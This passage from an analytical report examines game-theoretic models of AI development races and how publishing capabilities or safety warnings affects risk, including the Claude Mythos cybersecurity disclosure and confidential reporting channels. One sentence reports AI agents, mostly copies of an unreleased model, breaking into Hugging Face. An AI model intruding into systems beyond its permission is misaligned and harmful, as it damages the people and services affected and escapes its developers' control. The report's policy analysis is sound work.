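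Now suppose the capabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. With private information, the stronger team knows only that its own capability is low, so it sets its safety at 0.4 and the risk is 60%. If publication shows the team that it leads by 0.5, it can choose complete safety and still win, which removes the risk.

Averaging over all possible pairs shows which effect is larger.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Risk if e = 0.5, private | Risk if e = 0.5, public | Risk if e = 1, private | Risk if e = 1, public |
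|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 56% | 42% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 19% | 23% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% | 8% | 23% |

When μ is high, capability counts for more than corner-cutting, and publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, it takes risks only when it is weak, so the winner is a risky team only if both teams are weak. If capabilities are public, teams take risks when they are close in capability, which is more likely than both being weak.

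A developer always knows a good deal about its own models, so a disclosure rule moves the industry from private to public information. Under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, that step can raise or lower the risk. Their summary warning that information increases the danger is true of the step from knowing nothing, even about oneself, to knowing something. The difference in risk between private and public information also shrinks as more teams join the race. With five teams, e at 0.5 and μ at 2, the risk is 44% with private information and 45% with public.

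### When luck also decides

The assumption that the best performer always wins does much of the work. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the rest of the model but let the weaker side win by luck. The chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−m × lead in score)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a competitor wins 73% of the time if m is 5 and 88% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' race.

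Solving it with enmity at 0.5 gives these risks of disaster when both capabilities are public:

| Lead in capability | m = 5 | m = 10 | Best performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 51% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 15% | 0% |

Learning that a rival is close is alarming in every case, but it leads to disastrous cuts to safety only when small leads decide the race. If luck matters a lot, giving up safety adds little to the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In their plotted example, with e at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, the switch comes at an m of about 6.

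That number shouldn't be applied to AI, because nobody has measured m for AI and the switching point changes with the other values. At these values, when the best performer is certain to win, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49% with or without publication, so the extra danger disappears again.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as a technology matures, because researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942, the American government could forecast how long a bomb would take. If AI follows this course, publishing capabilities was safer a few years ago than it is now. Disclosures may also make races more decisive, since developers who see a chart of steady progress can become convinced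 that extra effort will reliably pay off.

The historical evidence for the model is thin. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But even after learning how few missiles the Soviet Union had, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Their example of a close rival fits the model better. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed Americans that the two programmes were close, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite project he had neglected.

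Learning that a rival is far ahead may not make a developer more cautious, either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people chose unsafe development more often when they were losing. Enmity between the rivals also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard waits to use a risky technology until it catches up if it is weak or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of that work, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

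### When developers can respond to each other

In both models, each side chooses its level of safety once. It learns how strong its rival is but never sees what the rival does, so it can't reward the rival for holding back or punish it for rushing. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two developers can change speed at any moment, from a full pause (0) to racing (1).

Meanwhile, safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Their progress determines the safety threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle at that date. If the more advanced developer goes above the threshold, both developers face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk lasts until the threshold catches up, even during a pause.

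A developer's profit grows at rate a as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate b as its rival's does, with a greater than b. (Fudenberg and Koh call these α and β.) Let h be the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as bad as it really is. Two patterns of behaviour can then sustain themselves. In the racing equilibrium, both developers always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader near the threshold usually waits for its rival to catch up, and the two then advance exactly as fast as safety does. Which is possible depends on h:

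- below (1 − g)(a − b), only racing is an equilibrium;
- between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing both are;
- above (1 − g)a, pacing is and racing at all times isn't.

In the middle range, both developers would prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone, because slowing down while a rival always races only gives away the lead. The chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, described this position in January 2026. According to Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too.

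Pacing also has to start early enough. If capability is already too far above the threshold, waiting for safety costs developers so much profit and leaves them exposed for so long that they race even in the pacing equilibrium.

### How long can progress stay hidden?

Restraint in this model depends on each developer seeing what the other does, but developers often use an AI model internally for months before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between reaching a capability and revealing it. A developer that secretly races while its rival holds back gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival notices. The rival then races too, but can't catch up.

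Their Proposition 4 compares the value of pacing, P, with the value of cheating, B(L). If the hazard is the same at every height above the threshold, and d is the rate at which developers discount future profit, the two values are

P = 1/(d − g(a − b))

B(L) = 1/A − (1/A − 1/C) × exp(−AL),

where A = h + d − a + bg and C = h + d − a + b. When h is below (1 − g)(a − b), pacing fails however short the lag. When h is at least (1 − g)a, pacing can hold however long it is. In between, pacing can hold only if L is no longer than L*, the lag at which B(L*) = P. (If the hazard rises with height, this middle result also requires it to stay below (1 − g)a everywhere.)

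This example uses invented values to show the scale. Time is in years, safety advances at half of full speed, a is 0.6, b is 0.4 and d is 0.3.

| Yearly rate of disaster above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 12% | 6 months |
| 15% | 15 months |
| 20% | Almost 3 years |
| 30% or more | Any |

Visibility matters most when developers see the danger as only just large enough to justify restraint. If they put the danger at 12%, cutting the lag from nine months to three would make pacing possible. At 5%, even complete openness would achieve nothing unless developers first came to believe that the danger was greater. A safety report could therefore help both by changing their estimate of the danger, h, and by showing that nobody is cheating.

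Shortening the lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag, so developers still need some reason to expect one another to hold back, as they did in the pause game.

The model assumes that a hidden system creates no risk until its developer deploys it. That assumption is out of date, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were mostly copies of an unreleased AI model. If systems are dangerous before deployment too, a developer that cheats risks disaster sooner, which makes cheating less attractive. Cheating also puts everyone else at risk before they know they need to respond.

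### Disclosure as a way to monitor restraint

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an embedded evaluator such as METR. The information has to reach the rival, or someone who can act in the rival's place. California's confidential summaries of internal-use risk therefore don't shorten the time it takes competitors to learn of each other's progress. They could help only if the state office that receives them either had the power to respond when a developer stopped cooperating or told the other developers that this had happened.

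Monitoring also has to cover speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast each company develops AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) argues that such audits can make development safer but won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster as it would without them.

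Gan's model contains a much stronger case for openness. In its illustrative scenario, three competing developers go from automating AI engineering to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule on research effort that applied to all three would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. If every developer instead published all its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace without a rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added.

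This result is about sharing the research itself. A system card shows rivals how good a model is but doesn't give them the means to match it, so it reveals the capability gap without removing the prize for being first. Gan also notes that real developers publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who read the findings too.

Public evidence of restraint might slow competitors even without an agreement. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that if one company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partially. How they respond depends on how the market divides the prize.

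Better monitoring can also make a race harder to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies developers who can stop only permanently and who learn that a rival has stopped after a random delay. If they learn too slowly, neither may ever stop, because the first to stop would fall behind for too long before its rival followed. But if each also suspects that the other would never stop under any circumstances, learning quickly tempts each to keep racing until it sees the other stop, and if both do this, neither ever stops.

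In one example, each developer gives its rival only an 8% chance of being willing to stop. With an average delay of three units of time, two willing developers can still stop together on a known date. With a delay of one unit, they never stop, because each loses little by checking first. With a delay of half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a willing rival will follow almost at once. The harmful middle range of delays exists in this example only if each developer gives its rival less than about a 12% chance of being willing. The result is therefore a poor reason to oppose monitoring in general, though a better one not to settle for moderately fast monitoring among developers that deeply distrust one another.

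### Which model fits?

The models give different results partly because they treat capability differently. In the one-off races it is a fixed strength, so revealing it only shows developers how hard they must compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model it is the result of earlier choices, so revealing it shows who has held back. A developer's actual time horizon reflects both fixed strength and earlier choices, so a high one may mean that the developer has better researchers or that it has quietly stopped holding back.

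They also differ on whether the race ends. Pacing works because a developer that cheats faces a rival that will race from then on. If the first to reach some level of capability gains a permanent advantage, the rival can no longer deter cheating by threatening to race. As developers neared that level, their behavior would look more like Armstrong and colleagues' race, even if they had held back until then.

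A regulator could look for these facts:

| What to find out | Publishing capabilities is more likely to weaken safety if | It is more likely to support restraint if |
|---|---|---|
| How soon a developer can respond to a rival | Its response would come after the race was decided | It can change speed while the outcome is still open |
| What a small lead is worth | It wins most of the market, or a lasting advantage | Followers regularly catch up |
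| What developers believe about the gap | They think they are far apart but are close | They think they are close but are far apart |
| How dangerous they think racing is | Not dangerous enough for them to give up the profit | Dangerous enough that each would hold back if others did |
| How long internal progress stays hidden | Many months | Weeks |
| What the report measures | Ability alone | Speed too, such as the computing power spent on research |

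A regulator with access to internal records could already estimate L directly by comparing the date when a developer first observed a capability with the date when outsiders learned of it. Past releases show how long a lead usually lasts. It is harder to establish what developers believe about the danger, because they may exaggerate it to slow their rivals down or play it down to avoid regulation. Their spending on safeguards that no law requires is probably better evidence than their statements.

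## When a safety warning speeds up a rival

In the race models, developers learn each other's capabilities directly. A safety warning can reveal progress even without capability scores, because a developer that has found a serious danger has probably built something powerful enough to pose it. The best-documented case is Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026.

### What Anthropic disclosed and what defenders did

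According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release it generally, but gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Google, a competing AI developer, was also a launch partner.

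The public part of the announcement showed how large the advance was. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's previous best model had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The researchers withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws it had found because they were still unpatched. For some of these, they published a hash, a short code calculated from a document that can later prove the document hasn't changed. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

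Defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with the earlier model. But open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard later listed 629 patches across all the flaws it had disclosed.

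### Did OpenAI speed up?

A week after the announcement, OpenAI extended a program for vetted defenders to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. The timing made the expansion look like a reply. Willison (2026), an independent developer, called the new model "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", but admitted missing that the program had begun in February. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that OpenAI was staggering the release of its next general model, then corrected the story because the security product was separate from that model.

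The public record doesn't show that Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's schedule. OpenAI was already preparing more capable models for the following months, and giving defenders more access is not the same as speeding up research. Rivals may also have known about Mythos before the warning. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a leaked draft that described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Because Anthropic's system card published the model's test scores alongside the warning, nobody can tell whether a rival was responding to the warning or to the scores.

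There is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to news of progress in general. It reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows how quickly a laboratory can redirect its researchers, but the rumors were about mathematics and contained no safety warning.

### How a warning leads to pursuit

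Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), which also discusses the Navier–Stokes episode, isolates the effect of a warning by assuming that it proves the danger and reveals nothing else. The numbers in Ding's example are invented, and the events happen in this order:

1. A developer tests its model. One test in five produces verifiable evidence of danger. The developer also knows whether it is advanced, meaning that it has reached a milestone but a rival could still catch up. Of developers with dangerous findings, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest.
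2. A developer with evidence either warns publicly or stays silent. Warning costs it anything from 0 to 12, for work such as checking the evidence and removing sensitive details. It also brings a return, which combines the developer's own benefit from a lower accident risk with any outside reward.
3. If there is a warning, defenders act on it and lower the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points.
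4. The rival decides whether to pursue. Pursuit gains it 10 if the developer is advanced and nothing otherwise. It costs the rival 3, plus another 3 if the danger is confirmed, because rushing is then likelier to cause an accident that hurts the rival too. After a warning, pursuit therefore pays only if the developer is at least 60% likely to be advanced.

Pursuit raises the probability of an accident by 4 percentage points. It also lowers the payoff of the developer that gave the warning, by 3 if that developer is advanced and by 1 if it isn't, because an advanced developer has a lead to lose.

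Suppose the return to reporting is 4. If the rival never pursued, every developer with a cost below 4 would warn. Advanced developers would then send 70% of the warnings, so the rival would do better to pursue. But if the rival always pursued, advanced developers would warn only when their cost was below 1, and other developers only when theirs was below 3. The advanced developers' share of warnings would fall to 44%, and the rival would do better not to pursue.

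In equilibrium, the rival pursues after 60.6% of warnings. Among developers with evidence of danger, 18.2% of the advanced ones and 28.3% of the others give a warning. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced developers, which leaves the rival indifferent between pursuing and keeping to its plans. With the same evidence, a developer whose reporting cost was 3 would stay silent if it was advanced but would warn if it wasn't.

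A safety warning can speed up a rival only if two conditions hold. First, dangerous findings must be strong enough evidence of progress. If fewer than 60% of developers with such findings were advanced, the rival would never pursue. Second, the rival must be able to catch up, because news of an unbeatable lead would discourage it.

### Why rewarding warnings can backfire

A regulator might respond to this silence by rewarding developers that report. A higher reward brings more warnings, and at first a larger share of them come from advanced developers. That makes pursuit more attractive, so the rival pursues more often, until enough advanced developers go silent again to bring the rival's belief that a warning comes from an advanced developer back to 60%. Over the range of rewards where the belief settles at 60%, doubling the return from reporting doubles both the number of warnings and the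 chance that each leads to pursuit, so total pursuit quadruples.

| Return to reporting | Advanced developers with evidence that report it | Other developers with evidence that report it | Public warnings followed by pursuit | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 11.3% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
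| 4 | 18.2% | 28.3% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 4, with a confidential channel too | 31.3% | 32.6% | 8.3% | −0.159 |

A warning removes 3 points of risk and pursuit adds 4, so warnings increase risk on average once pursuit follows more than 75% of them. Pursuit reaches that rate at a return of 4.95, and risk is lowest at half that return. Some reward lowers risk because developers bear only part of the harm from an accident and would otherwise warn too seldom. The changes in the last column are small because most tests find no danger and most developers that do find it don't warn anyone.

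If defenders could remove more than 4 points of risk after each warning, warnings would lower risk even if pursuit by a rival were certain. The backlog of unpatched flaws after the Mythos announcement suggests that paying for more maintainers could be a safer way to encourage warnings than paying developers to issue them.

Under the same assumptions, a law that made developers publish every dangerous finding would raise accident risk by 0.2 points, because 70% of the reports would come from advanced developers and the rival would always pursue. If developers instead had to send every finding to defenders in confidence, and defenders responded just as well, risk would fall by 0.6 points. This calculation leaves out that developers might test less if they had to report what they found. It also assumes the findings would reach people who can act on them, which California's confidential reports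 to a state office don't guarantee.

### Adding a confidential channel

In Ding's example, a confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it removes 2 points of risk instead of 3. When the return to a public warning is 4, the return to a confidential report is 3.75. An advanced developer therefore gives up only 0.25 by reporting confidentially, but would lose 3 if a public warning led the rival to pursue. If pursuit followed more than 8.3% of public warnings (0.25 divided by 3), every advanced developer would report confidentially. The public warnings would then all come from less advanced developers and the rival would have no reason to pursue, so pursuit settles at 8.3%.

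The confidential channel lowers risk mostly by making public warnings safer. Developers use it for less than a quarter of their reports, and those reports account for only 0.029 of the 0.159-point fall in risk. The rest comes from public warnings, each of which lowers risk by an average of 2.7 points with the channel, compared with 0.6 without it.

Closing the public channel would be a mistake in this example, because confidential reports alone would lower risk by only 0.125 points. When there is no outside reward, public warnings alone lower risk slightly more than confidential reports alone (0.020 points against 0.017), because pursuit is rare and public warnings reach more defenders.

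This works only if both kinds of report earn the same outside reward. If only public warnings earned it, an advanced developer would lose more by reporting confidentially (3.5) than it would from pursuit, and nobody would use the channel. A legal protection or public commendation available only to developers that publish could have this effect. The rival must also not see the confidential reports, which is hard to arrange when some of the defenders are also AI developers, as in Project Glasswing.

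### When voluntary warnings are sure to lower risk

Ding proves that if a developer's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings lower that risk overall, even counting the risk that pursuit adds. Warning costs the developer money, and pursuit may lose it business. If pursuit added more accident risk than defenders removed, the developer would be paying to make itself less safe, so it wouldn't warn. This reasoning doesn't depend on the invented numbers.

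The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The developer must get no outside reward, whether from publicity, legal protection or a subsidy. It must be exposed to the same accident that pursuit makes more likely, so the guarantee can fail if a warning protects the developer's own customers while pursuit endangers other people. The developer must also judge correctly how defenders and the rival will respond, and the evidence must be genuine. Even then, the result shows only that public warnings are better than none, not that they are better than confidential ones.

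The guarantee also can't help if nobody warns. In the example, silence can persist when the return is 1 or less. If the rival would treat any warning as proof that the developer was advanced, it would respond to every warning by pursuing, so no developer would find warning worthwhile. Ding argues that this belief is unreasonable, because less advanced developers have the most to gain from warning.

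The model leaves out attackers, who also read warnings. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study public advice in a game where whatever the defender gains, the attacker loses. In one example, each guesses which of two places holds a treasure, and they split it if they both find it. Each gets half on average if neither knows where it is. A defender who alone knows gets three quarters, but if both know, each gets half again. Mattsson and colleagues also show that partial disclosure can sometimes help the defender without helping the attacker. Their game is about advice from an AI model, but the same problem arises with reports of software flaws, and security researchers normally withhold the details until users have had time to install a fix. A patched flaw stays patched, so defenders who act first can gain more from disclosure than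 this game implies. Even a warning without details may attract attackers by revealing that AI makes flaws easier to find.

### Are warnings marketing?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing". The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing the details.

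Two questions help in judging such a charge. One is how easily a developer could have sent the same signal without the facts behind it, and the other is what it gave up to send it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies both tests to claims by AI developers. Anthropic does well on the first. It can't fake a flaw that Mozilla confirms and fixes. By May, outside firms or Anthropic itself had also checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model rated as serious, and 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. The hashes also make it harder to rewrite the findings afterwards. But a hash doesn't show that a flaw is serious until the document behind it is published, and Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for a security company, found that Anthropic didn't update its public ledger of flaws from 22 May until about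 September.

Independent tests support a more limited claim than the headlines made. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was better at cyberattacks than earlier models but couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Researchers at the security firm AISLE found that widely available models could already find some of the same flaws. AISLE's chief executive, Stanislav Fort, told Axios that restricting a new model made more sense as a response to its ability to write attacks than to its ability to find flaws. Schneier's objection is therefore stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them, since Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting them than Anthropic's earlier models.

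Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest product when it restricted the model, but the cost may have been smaller than it looked. The leaked draft described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, and partners were to pay for it once their free credits ran out.

A true warning can also be good marketing. In Ding's model, publicity counts as an outside reward. If Anthropic expected the announcement to win it customers, its willingness to warn no longer proves that the warning lowered risk on balance, even if the evidence behind the warning was solid.

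### Warnings that rivals don't believe

Ding's rival accepts the evidence of danger and may respond by speeding up. Real rivals may instead suspect that a competitor is exaggerating the danger to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies this problem in a race between two laboratories. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

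The laboratories can get stuck in what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, where fear of losing their place in the race leads them to set the level of risk at which they would act so high that even compelling warnings don't produce joint action. Disclosing evidence selectively to make a warning sound more severe can make this worse, because it undermines trust in all the evidence the laboratories share. A warning is most credible to a rival that is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

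This is in tension with Ding's result, because the close rival that may be best able to check a warning is also the most likely to think it can catch up. A trusted outside evaluator could help by confirming the danger to rivals that can't yet test for it, without publishing the detailed scores that would show them how far behind they are. It would also have to report the evidence against the danger, or rivals could suspect it of exaggerating too.

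### Would a warning shot stop the race?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a disaster serious enough to frighten everyone but small enough to survive would not by itself persuade developers to slow down. Some people hope such a warning shot would work where reports had failed, but in Tan's view, a catastrophe that would hurt every developer equally gives none of them a reason to let a rival go first.

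Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers are racing to deploy a dangerous system. The winner gets 100 if all goes well, and the loser gets nothing. Whoever deploys first, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 1,000. Going first is worth 80 − 200, or −120, and letting the rival go first is worth −200. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each is still 80 better off going first than letting the rival do so. That advantage would still be 80 if each stood to lose 10,000 in a catastrophe. A warning shot that raised everyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 50% would reduce the advantage to 50 but wouldn't eliminate it.

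In Tan's model, a greater shared danger widens the range of conditions in which developers deploy even though they expect deployment to leave them worse off. Different payoffs would change their behavior. In the example, the winner's advantage disappears if it alone must pay an extra 400 after a catastrophe, or if the two developers agree in advance to split the prize. A warning shot could therefore help if it led governments to impose liability or developers to agree to share the gains. Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone, but Tan argues that liability can still deter unsafe deployment because the same failures would also cause smaller disasters.

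The argument depends on the rival deploying anyway. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the model describes developers deciding whether to start a race, not developers already in one. But in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, developers already racing can hold back. The danger doesn't cancel out in that model, because a developer that races creates risk that both would otherwise have avoided. A warning shot could therefore make restraint possible, though not certain, by raising developers' estimate of the danger.

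A warning shot might also fail because people get used to warnings. *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that early signs of danger are small and unimpressive, and make researchers less concerned about later ones, so there may never be a single event that alarms everyone. The disclosures of 2026 had more effect than this argument suggests, since they helped build support among AI companies' own employees for a slowdown.

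## How to choose what to publish, and how to check afterwards whether it did harm

Besides publishing a worrying test result or keeping it secret, a developer can show it to some readers before others, send it to a government office, delay publication until someone has repeated the test, or include it in an industry-wide total. Each of these options reduces a particular kind of harm, so the developer first has to work out which harm to expect.

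### Readers first, then numbers, then rivals

The publisher starts by listing each group of readers, the decision that the finding might change for them, when they must decide, and who would suffer from a mistake. Each entry needs to be specific, such as "hospital IT managers deciding this month whether to replace a mail server", because "the public" is too broad to show what readers need and when.

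Next come the inputs: the report's precision α (counting possible bias as well as random error), the readers' private precision β, their coordination motive r, the socially best coordination r*, and the precision of what the public already knows. Rough ranges are often enough. If r* isn't negative, overreaction can't make publication worse than silence when any one of these is true:

- r is below (1 + r*)/2, which means below one half when matching has no social value.
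- The report is at least as precise as the readers' own tests.
- Existing public knowledge is at least an eighth as precise as those tests, and its errors are independent of the report's.

These shortcuts cover only how well each reader's own decision fits the danger. The publisher must still check whether the report would discourage independent testing, distort an industry-wide average, or change a decision that depends on whether others join.

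The publisher then asks what rivals would infer from the draft. A developer can test this by giving the draft to engineers outside the project and asking them to guess the model's test scores and how many months it is ahead of rivals' models. If their guesses are much more accurate than guesses made from public information alone, the draft reveals more than a warning needs to.

The publisher chooses a form of release only after that. Full publication is the natural starting point because it is the easiest to check. A publisher that wants a narrower release should name the harm it aims to prevent and set a date for the restriction to end.

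| Form of release | What speaks for it | Cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can check the finding | Rivals and attackers read it too | Rivals bring research forward |
| Publication with error ranges and raw results | Readers can weigh the report properly and reanalyse it | Raw results may reveal a lead or spoil the test for later models | People quote one figure without its range |
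| Some readers first | Defenders get a head start, and fewer people repeat the same error | Early readers can profit from what they know | Everyone else hears within days |
| Confidential channel | Defenders learn of the danger and rivals don't | Outsiders can't see whether anyone acted | Reports pile up unanswered |
| Delay until someone replicates the result | Fewer false alarms | Defenders lose time | The release date keeps moving |
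| Industry totals | No company loses customers for being candid | Nobody knows which company to hold responsible | Readers work out who is behind the figures |
| Several independent reports | Errors partly cancel | More evaluators need money and access | The reports agree because they share tests or data |

### How many readers should see it first?

Economists have worked out the arithmetic of releasing a finding to only some readers. Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, argue that an authority should always make its information as precise as possible but should sometimes withhold it from part of the audience. They use Morris and Shin's beauty contest, in which matching has no social value. In the 2006 version of their paper, the best share of readers is

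(α + β)/(3rβ),

or everyone if that comes to more than 1. Everyone should therefore see the report if r is one third or less, or if the report is at least twice as precise as private tests.

In the running example, with r = 0.8, β = 4 and a system card of precision α = 1, the expected loss is lowest when 52% of developers see the card. The loss is then 0.23, compared with 0.25 if nobody sees it and 0.36 if everybody does. Developers who see the card know that many others haven't, so they give it a weight of 0.30, instead of the 0.56 they would give it if everybody had seen it. The small gain over not releasing the card disappears if 78% of developers see it, and any wider release does more harm than releasing nothing.

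Leaks make such a release harder to control. *Optimal Public Information Dissemination* (Hüning and Meub, 2016) models a leak by having the remaining readers act later, after they hear a garbled version of the report. The first readers expect this and rely more on the report. When the report is as precise as private tests and r is close to 1, the best share of readers to give it to first is 67% without leaks. That share falls to 38% if the garbled version has a correlation of 0.5 with the original, and to 28% if the correlation is 0.75. If the correlation is above 0.5, it can be best to withhold a very noisy report.

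Cornand and Heinemann expect early readers to have some reason to keep the report to themselves, because sharing it would give up an advantage over competitors. AI companies can't count on that, since their employees change jobs and talk to journalists.

Another problem is that when experimenters hid a public signal from two students in each group of seven, the other five still relied on it almost as much as before. Their behaviour implied a weight of 0.49 on the card in the running example. If developers gave it that weight, showing the card to 52% of them would produce a loss of 0.28, which is worse than publishing nothing.

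For AI, who reads the report first therefore matters more than how many people read it. Defenders and regulators usually gain the most from seeing it early and have the least reason to imitate one another. But giving a few readers a head start is a poor choice when the finding could support a joint pause, because a pause needs common knowledge, meaning that all parties know the finding and know that the others know it too.

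### A channel for warnings that rivals don't see

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 66 experts to propose a confidential reporting channel for the United States. Developers, outside evaluators and independent researchers would send evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator, preferably a government office. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to those who could respond, such as government agencies, AI companies or firms that make DNA to order. The aim is to give them as much time as possible to respond before the capability becomes public, so the channel would delay publication but not replace it.

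In one of their scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA checks the result and informs the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model but achieves very little with it.

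The scenario assumes that the agency has people who can check the test and that patching keeps up with discovery. Patching didn't keep up after Anthropic's Mythos announcement. O'Brien and colleagues also found reasons why people might not report at all. Companies fear that a leak from the government would expose trade secrets or damage their reputation. A researcher whose test leads a model to infer classified nuclear information could face criminal penalties. If the rules define "dangerous capability" vaguely, companies may flood the coordinator with trivial reports, or hold back serious ones because they aren't sure the law protects them.

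Their list of defenders includes other AI companies, so sharing findings with defenders could still lead rivals to pursue the same abilities. A coordinator could reduce that risk by telling rivals which flaw to fix or safeguard to adopt, while withholding the evidence about the model's abilities. The plan also relied partly on a reporting duty in a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

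### Waiting, pooling and repeating

A delay helps if the publisher uses it to make the report more precise. The card with precision 1 does harm when the public has no other evidence, because the loss is 0.36, compared with 0.25 for silence. If a second evaluator publishes an independent result of the same precision, the loss falls to 0.28. It drops below the loss from silence only with a third result, which lowers it to 0.22, and a fourth lowers it to 0.18. A publisher who plans to wait for replication should therefore decide in advance how many results would be enough, and set a date for publishing whatever exists by then.

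Reports from independent evaluators are more useful than extra repetitions of one test. Suppose a budget would buy either one report with a random error variance of 0.25 or four reports from different evaluators with a variance of 1 each. Suppose also that each evaluator's method has a bias with a variance of 1.5. The single report has a precision of 0.57. The average of the four reports has a precision of 1.6 if the evaluators' biases are independent, but only 0.57 if they all use the same tasks and share the bias.

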